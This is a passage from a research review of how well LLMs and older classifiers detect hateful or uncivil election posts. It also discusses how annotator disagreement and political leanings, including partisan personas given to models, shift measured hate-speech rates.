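| Political tweets, first set | Uncivil | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.61 |
| Political tweets, second set | Impolite | Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 |
| Political tweets, third set | Uncivil | GPT-5.5 | 0.68 |
| Spanish tweets about protests | Toxic | Gemma 4 26B | 0.89 |

These are the best scores for each task, picked after the test, so a researcher choosing a model beforehand would do slightly worse. On the Congress tweets, the best F1 score was 0.56, which corresponds to about 49 uncivil tweets correctly flagged and 76 errors. Stance was often easier to detect, as it had been in 2020. The best F1 scores were 0.95 for views on the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh and 0.91 for views on the Women's March.

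The Spanish score is high partly because an unusually large share of the tweets were toxic. Hilbig's figures imply that about half were, and that the model caught 89% of the toxic tweets and wrongly flagged about 11% of the others. If only 12% had been toxic, the same error rates would have given an F1 score of about 0.66, within the range of the English results.

### Three causes of poor scores

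Detectors can do badly on election posts because their training data included too little of the language, because the posts come from a different topic or period than the training data, or because the meaning of a post depends on political context. All three problems could affect a Hindi classifier trained on film reviews and tested on election tweets, and its score wouldn't show which mattered most. A few comparisons can roughly separate these causes.

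**Little training data in the language.** Yu and colleagues compared two models on the same five Korean collections, one trained on text in many languages and the other on Korean online comments. The Korean model scored two to five points higher on every collection. Each comparison used the same topic, period and labels, so the gain came from the model and its training data. Korean has plenty of online text, and the gain could be much larger in a language with little.

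Goyal and colleagues trained BERT only on the 2016 and 2020 US debates and tested it on one from 2024. It did about as well as when all the years were mixed, with an F1 score of 0.69 against 0.68. It found 34 of 38 attacks and raised 27 false alarms. But this was an easy test of whether a detector holds up over time, because Trump took part in every debate and the format hardly changed. The Korean classifiers had scored between 0.78 and 0.90 on their original collections, and their combined vote scored 0.66 on the 2024 comments. This drop combines the effects of the newer period, the move to political news and different labelling rules.

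**Missing political context.** The lotus is the symbol of the Bharatiya Janata Party, and its Hindi name, *kamal*, is also a common first name. When the *CHUNAV* researchers used software to find the targets of hateful tweets, it tagged *kamal* as a person. They gave up on the software and labelled the targets by hand. Training on more Hindi text would help a model learn that *kamal* can mean a party, but the model would still need the rest of the tweet to tell which meaning applies.

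Low scores can also come from the labels themselves, as with the tweet about Gandhi's claim, and no detector can fix that.

### Comparing the remedies

The table shows what the main remedies gained. The rows use different posts and measures, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

| Remedy | Tested on | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training BERT on local examples | US election tweets | F1 0.14 and 0.29 | F1 0.53 |
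| Training a small LLM on local examples | US debates | F1 0.28 | F1 0.31 |
| Adding the article's headline | Fox News comments, 2016 | F1 0.50 | F1 0.55 |
| Adding a summary of the article | Korean comments, scored against the pooled machine votes | F1 0.85 | F1 0.81 |
| Adding a definition to the prompt | The same Korean comments | F1 0.85 | F1 0.88 |
| Adding a summary of the author's past posts | US forum posts, for stance and not hate | 34% to 42.5% accuracy | 53.5% to 74% accuracy |

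Local training data gave the largest gain in detecting hostile posts, but it works less well for a small LLM. Goyal and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on the debates. Its false alarms fell from 46 to 31, while the number of sentences without a usable label rose from 45 to 86 out of 224.

Hateful examples are also scarce. *CHUNAV* had only 970, so it translated each one into ten languages and back into Hindi, which added 9,700 reworded copies. Researchers who do this have to set the test tweets aside first. Otherwise the test will include reworded versions of the training tweets, and the detector's score will be too high.

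Simply attaching the earlier messages in a thread lowered performance on one set of tweets. Adding headlines to Fox News comments improved performance, but the study's design may explain part of the gain. Added text can give a model useful context, but the model can also misinterpret it.

A program can give a model context on current events by searching for recent news about the people named in a post. Yu and colleagues tested a simpler version, adding a three-sentence summary of the article that each comment appeared under. Judging from the published scores, the summary raised the share of comments that the models labelled offensive from about 75% to about 87%. People had called only 35% of the hand-labelled comments offensive, so the summary probably moved the models further from human judgement. The researchers suspect that the article's content biased the models, and note that political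 comments often express the writer's loyalties more than a reaction to the story.

*Exploiting contextual information to improve stance detection in informal political discourse* (Sucu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) asked seven LLMs whether the person who wrote a forum post was on the left or the right. This differs from detecting hate, since many people with strong views never attack anyone. The posts date from 2006 or earlier, and the posters had stated their own affiliation. A model wrote a profile of each poster from their older posts, covering political leaning, usual topics and whom they criticised, and the researchers added it to the prompt.

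Adding a profile raised accuracy by 17.5 to 38.5 percentage points, but this overstates how much better the models understood the posts. Without a profile, all seven scored below 50%, which is worse than guessing at random between left and right. The prompt also allowed "unknown", which always counted as wrong. With a profile, the models could copy the author's leaning as guessed there without reading the post closely.

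An author's profile could still help with two known problems in detecting hate speech. If it shows that the author usually condemns slurs, a quoted slur is easier to interpret. It also indicates the author's likely party, which helped Hua and colleagues work out which candidate a hostile reply was aimed at. But the detector may start to classify the person rather than the post, and count a harmless post as hate because its author has a hateful history, as in the German collection.

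Ten well-chosen past posts gave 66% accuracy, and 50 raised it only to 70%, so profiles needn't be long. But building them requires access to people's old posts, which platforms have made harder to get, and creates a record of each person's politics.

**Local reviewers.** None of these studies measured how much a final count improves when people who know the local politics check it. There is better evidence that reviewers need time and shared rules. In the 2020 US study, two annotators at first agreed on which tweets were hateful or offensive no more often than chance (a score of −0.02, where 1 is perfect agreement). After two rounds of discussion and rewritten instructions, they reached 0.73. A third annotator, using only the finished instructions, reached 0.62 with one of them. All three were German-speaking students of computational linguistics, and the instructions had to be expanded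 to cover abbreviations the first two had missed, such as "BS". The three Hindi annotators knew Indian politics well and reached 0.75, but they also needed several revisions.

### What it costs

LLM labelling is cheap enough that cost is rarely the deciding factor. In May 2026, Hilbig spent about $4 on 16,425 labels from the small model GPT-5.4-nano and estimated that GPT-5.5 would cost about $71. At those rates, labelling the 800,000 posts in Doctor and colleagues' study of violent rhetoric against US officials would cost roughly $200 with the small model or $3,500 with the larger one. Across all 34 tasks, the larger model's average F1 score was only 0.03 higher.

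Models that run on a researcher's own computer cost nothing per post and keep the text private. The researcher can also save the exact version for the next election, which was impossible with Perspective. Gemma 4 31B, the best of those Hilbig tried, took about 29 minutes to process 500 texts on a laptop, so 800,000 posts would take about a month.

Putting several posts into one prompt saves time, but with 20 Congress tweets in each prompt, 16% of GPT-5.5's answers were unusable. If a program drops the affected posts without warning, and they are not typical of the rest, the measured share of hostile posts will be wrong.

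### Have newer models solved the problem?

The debates provide the best evidence that LLMs largely outperform older detectors. HateBERT flagged almost everything, and BERT scored only 0.68 even after training on labelled debate sentences. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher with just a short written instruction. GPT-4o, the oldest of the five LLMs, scored far below the others, which suggests fast progress. The newest models have since overtaken all five.

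Poor labels can also hide how good a model is. If two careful annotators agree only moderately, even a perfect detector can't score anywhere near 1.0 against the labels of one of them. A single annotator labelled most of the 2020 US tweets, so the labels may account for part of the shortfall in the 0.56 to 0.68 scores. Newer models also contain much more information about past politics than BERT did, so they need less explanation of old scandals and nicknames.

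In Hilbig's tests, the best commercial model for each task beat the best laptop model by an average of only 0.015. If the remaining errors came mainly from weak models, the stronger models should have made far fewer. The small gap fits errors caused by vague definitions, inconsistent labels or missing facts, which a more capable model can't remove by itself. It also weakens the case for progress, because part of the gain in the debate test may come from how closely the definition of a personal attack each model applied happened to match the annotators'.

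False alarms are a practical problem. DeepSeek-V3, the best model in the debates, wrongly flagged 13 of 189 harmless sentences, or 6.9%. That does little damage when 16% of sentences are attacks, but if only 1% of posts were hateful, the same error rates would make about 88% of its flags wrong. The Korean models flagged more than half of the harmless comments, and the clearest examples were criticism of people in power. If criticism of the government doubles before a vote, a detector that makes this mistake will report a surge of offensive speech.

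The tests also leave out much of what makes hate speech hard to detect during elections. The researchers on the Hindi study removed tweets that depended on local circumstances, and the debates contain no coded language from online forums. A model tested on old tweets may have been trained on them, and even on their labels, whereas the events of the current campaign are new to every model. Hilbig acknowledges that the benchmark can't rule out such earlier exposure.

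How well detectors do therefore depends on the task. The LLMs tested are already useful for choosing which posts people should read. In the Korean sample, the LLM vote found every offensive comment but also led to 54 unnecessary reviews. For estimating the share of posts that are hateful, the evidence supports the doubts about detectors. False-positive rates varied from 7% to 69% between tests, so a rate measured in one election can't be applied to another.

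Researchers can measure a detector's errors by hand-labelling posts from their own election. But when hate is rare, the 100 to 300 cases that Hilbig recommends starting with are too few to measure recall, the share of hateful posts the detector catches.

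## Disagreement over what counts as hateful in politics

People who label political posts often disagree about which ones are hateful. Researchers usually settle this by majority vote, which removes the disagreement from the data. They then use the winning labels to calculate the share of posts counted as hateful and to score detectors. Two teams that recruit different annotators can therefore get different shares from the same posts.

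### From several votes to one label

*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts the ways researchers turn several people's answers into one label: 48 datasets use a simple majority, 27 bring in extra annotators, eight settle disputes in meetings and nine throw disputed posts away. Only three of the surveyed datasets report the annotators' political leanings, so for almost all the others nobody can check whether the votes split along party lines.

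A common measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement they would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of posts that both annotators label the same way, and pₑ is the share they would be expected to label the same way if each flagged as many posts as before, but at random. Suppose two annotators each flag 10 of 100 posts as hateful, with five posts in common. They agree on these five and on the 85 that neither flagged, so pₒ is 0.90. By chance they would agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so κ = 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. The 90% agreement is high mainly because most posts are harmless and neither annotator flagged them. For three or more annotators, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale.

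The result of a majority vote also depends on who the annotators are. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, ran a pilot on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Their US annotators were 66% Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% Independents. If researchers drew panels of three at random from that pool, Democrats would hold a majority on about 73% of panels and Republicans on about 13%. A comment that offended most Republicans and hardly anyone else would usually be labelled harmless, and the label would not show that people disagreed.

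People who label posts for hate speech often disagree. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, examined HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 43% of the disagreements were only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

The workers also marked the words that justified their choice. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed over whether a post was hate speech or only offensive, the two workers' marked words overlapped by more than half. That is evidence against careless reading, since both noticed the same insult and classed it differently, although someone who chose between the two labels on a whim would probably mark the same insult too. HateXplain has no information on the workers' politics, so it can't show whether the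 disagreements were political.

### How far partisans differ

For their main study, Weerasooriya and colleagues had at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents label each of 2,310 comments on YouTube news videos by CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Of these comments, 600 were about guns and another 600 were about abortion. The researchers then compared the groups' majority answers. For example, Democrats found a comment that equated diversity with fewer white people offensive, but Republicans did not. Democrats and Independents agreed most, but their kappa was only 0.43. On guns, some pairs of groups had a negative kappa, which means they agreed less than chance would predict.

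The study's design probably increased the disagreement. The annotators judged how offensive they personally found each comment, which is more subjective than judging whether it is hate speech. In addition, nine automatic classifiers had split almost evenly on about a third of the comments.

The annotators also guessed what members of the other groups would find offensive. Democrats and Independents largely agreed about what would offend Republicans, but their guesses matched Republicans' own answers poorly. A panel can therefore have a high kappa and still misjudge what offends the people it is trying to represent.

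Two surveys suggest that people agree more about hate speech itself. *Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024) found that Democrats and Republicans largely agree on which hate speech should be censored by platforms, but wrongly believe that they disagree. In *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* (Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues, 2025), 2,622 Germans and Americans judged invented posts modelled on real cases. The type and severity of the message affected their judgements more than the context did. People may therefore agree across party lines about clear and severe hate, and disagree mostly about borderline posts, which campaigns produce in large numbers.

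### Six language models and 34 people

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) presents USE24-XD, the largest test of such labels on election posts. The dataset is built from 97,696 posts on X, dated 17 October 2024 to 16 July 2025, that contain both "election" and "2024". It excludes reposts, duplicates and posts of fewer than five words.

Six LLMs labelled every post: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 and Llama 3.1. Each marked five categories true or false, so a post could have several labels or none. For each category, the researchers then took the majority vote of the trio of models that best matched human labels. In the final dataset, 59.6% of posts have at least one label, but the labels include satire and speculation, which was the most common, so this figure is not the share of hateful posts.

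For comparison, 34 US workers on Mechanical Turk labelled a random 1,000 of the posts, with three people labelling each one. The table gives the average agreement between pairs of models and between pairs of people.

| Category | Models: same label | Models: kappa | People: same label | People: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 91.0% | 0.75 | 82.9% | 0.43 |
| Hate speech | 94.8% | 0.62 | 91.3% | 0.32 |
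| Sensationalism | 82.8% | 0.60 | 68.3% | 0.23 |
| Speculation | 78.8% | 0.58 | 67.9% | 0.21 |
| Satire | 94.2% | 0.53 | 92.1% | 0.16 |

Annotators agreed on hate speech labels 91.3% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.32 and their Krippendorff's alpha 0.18. Kappa for individual groups of annotators ranged from −0.02 to 0.65. Each batch had only 25 posts, and many batches had at most two hateful posts, so a single changed vote could change the result a lot.

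The models agreed with one another much more than people did, but they may have learned similar patterns from similar text, so their agreement doesn't show that they are more accurate. Agreement with the human majority on hate speech ranged from a kappa of 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.46 for GPT-4o, and the three-model votes averaged 0.43. The share of posts that the models labelled as hate ranged from 4.3% to 8.6%, so switching models between the baseline and the election could by itself look like a surge.

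Human annotators who were politically further to the right were more likely to label a post as hate speech, with a correlation of about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. Republicans used the label more than other groups did. Wang and colleagues describe the political differences as statistically reliable but small.

Calling the party difference reliable overstates the evidence, because only three of the 34 annotators were Republicans, and one who flagged posts freely could account for much of the difference. The statistical test also treated about 3,000 judgements as independent, although they came from 34 people. If every annotator was equally likely to see each post, fewer than 2% of the panels had two Republicans, so the majority labels barely reflect any distinct Republican view.

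The labeling instructions may have caused some of the political difference. They counted false statements that damage a person's reputation as hate speech, which the United Nations and Meta definitions do not. Partisans often dispute whether a damaging claim about a candidate is false, so a Republican and a Democrat could follow the same instructions and label the same post differently.

### Asking a model to judge as a partisan

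Pihulski and Kocoń (2025), in *Language, Culture, and Ideology*, tested how much an LLM's labels change when it is told to imitate someone with a particular political viewpoint. They had eight models judge whether 300 tweets about the 2020 US election, in English and in Polish and Russian translation, would offend a far-right, moderate conservative, centrist or progressive person. The person's nationality (American, Polish or Russian) matched the language of the tweet.

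The researchers measured how closely the characters' labels matched using correlations. A value near 1 means two characters flagged mostly the same tweets, and a negative value means one tended to flag what the other accepted. In DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, two large models that reason before answering, the correlation between the far-right and progressive characters' labels ranged from −0.37 to 0.01. In DeepSeek-V3, a large model without that step, every pair of characters had a correlation of at least 0.41, so the political instruction made much less difference. Changing a character's language and nationality but not its politics altered only 8–9% of DeepSeek-R1's labels.

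The shifts between viewpoints were much larger. DeepSeek-R1 labeled 46% of the tweets differently when it judged as a Polish moderate conservative than when it judged as an American progressive. But the prompts partly specified how the characters would react. The moderate conservative's profile, for instance, described her as someone who "dislikes extreme rhetoric from both sides" and might find vulgar tweets offensive. The study compared the characters only with one another, so it doesn't show whether real conservatives or progressives would have chosen the same labels.

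In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had models answer a political questionnaire in the role of 200,000 invented characters, then selected 400 extreme ones for each model. Playing these characters barely changed the models' accuracy at detecting hate speech in 10,000 posts about identity groups such as Muslims, women and Black people. The share of posts that Llama 3.1 70B labelled as hate speech ranged from 31.5% for right-wing authoritarian characters to 36.7% for left-wing libertarian ones.

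The differences were larger on 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all of which human annotators had labelled hateful. The table shows the share each model flagged.

| Target of the post | Llama 8B, left | Llama 8B, right | Llama 70B, left | Llama 70B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66.4% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Democrats | 54.8% | 41.5% | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% | 55.5% | 68.0% |
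| Right-wingers | 56.6% | 42.5% | 63.1% | 75.9% |

The smaller Llama flagged more of everything when it played a left-wing character. The larger one flagged more attacks on its character's own side, with gaps of 12 to 19 points in the table. This bias could create a surge in a count that includes attacks on parties, even if the amount of hate stays the same. Suppose 100 hateful posts a week target Democrats before a debate and 100 target Republicans after it. At the larger model's rates, the count would fall 14% with left-wing characters and rise 39% with right-wing ones.

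Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, compared the effects of the political role assigned to a model and the wording of its instructions. They gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models 13,320 posts about ten identity groups, half of the posts hateful, using 300 combinations of instructions and other details for each political role. Each model returned a probability that a post was hateful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of the average probability was at most 0.13 across the characters' politics and descriptions. Across instruction wordings, it was 0.06 to 0.10 in seven models and 0.22 in the smallest.

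In both this study and the one by Civelli and colleagues, political roles therefore made only a modest difference when posts attacked identity groups. They mattered much more when the target was a political group. But hate is much rarer among ordinary election posts than in these tests, so their effect there could be larger or smaller.

### Error, or a real difference of opinion?

One view, supported by good evidence, is that disagreement is mostly error, which clearer rules and better annotators can reduce. Before Wang and colleagues tightened their entry requirements, many workers marked every category true or every category false. Discussing cases and rewriting the instructions also greatly improved agreement between Grimminger and Klinger's annotators.

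Rules can settle some common election cases. For *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026), five Danish political science students labelled posts using written principles, including that accusing someone of being hateful is not itself hateful unless the post also degrades them. Without such a rule, two careful people could easily label the same accusation differently.

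But detailed rules don't always produce agreement. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, cites earlier work in which people labelling German posts agreed little even with detailed guidelines. Anyone writing the rules also has to decide whether attacks over politics count as hateful. The Danish students' definition covers attempts to degrade people over political differences, while Meta's does not.

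The other view is that much of the disagreement is real and that researchers should report it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, attributes some of it to people who give poor labels to earn more money, but also cites ambiguous language and differences linked to gender, race, age and political orientation. Random mistakes would not line up with party, so a partisan split in the labels is evidence of a real difference. Muhumuza and colleagues propose replacing the choice between "hate speech" and "offensive" with a scale of harm. They also propose including people from the targeted communities among the annotators and providing fair pay and mental health support.

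Reporting every split has a drawback too, because it treats careless labels the same as considered judgements. Researchers could separate the two by asking the same people to relabel some posts a few weeks later. People who contradict themselves are making errors, while people who repeat their answers and still differ from others have a stable disagreement. None of these studies of political labels had people relabel posts later.

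Clearer rules are most useful for questions such as whether a quoted slur counts as hateful. For attacks on parties, or for phrases that could express either a policy view or contempt for a group, a rule makes the labels consistent but doesn't settle the political disagreement. In those cases, researchers need to state the rule and show how the result changes for people who reject it.

### The same posts with and without a surge

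Suppose researchers collect 10,000 posts about Dana Brook's town in an ordinary week and 10,000 more in election week. Each sample includes 100 posts with slurs that everybody considers hateful. Posts saying "send them all home" about local migrants rise from 50 to 150. Group A counts the phrase as hate speech, while group B considers it a harsh opinion about immigration. The last two rows of the table show the expected result when the researchers draw panels of three at random from a mixed pool and each panel votes.

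| Who labels the posts | Ordinary week | Election week | Change in hate share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A only | 1.5% | 2.5% | +67% |
| Group B only | 1.0% | 1.0% | None |
| Panels from a pool that is two-thirds group A | 1.4% | 2.1% | +54% |
| Panels from a pool that is one-third group A | 1.1% | 1.4% | +23% |

A study that published only one panel's result would report a surge of 54% or 23%, depending on which annotators it had recruited, and readers couldn't tell that the whole increase came from one disputed phrase. The first two rows would show them that slurs had stayed level, and they could decide for themselves whether "send them all home" should count as hateful. If slurs had also doubled, both panels would have found a surge, and the choice of annotators would have affected only its size.
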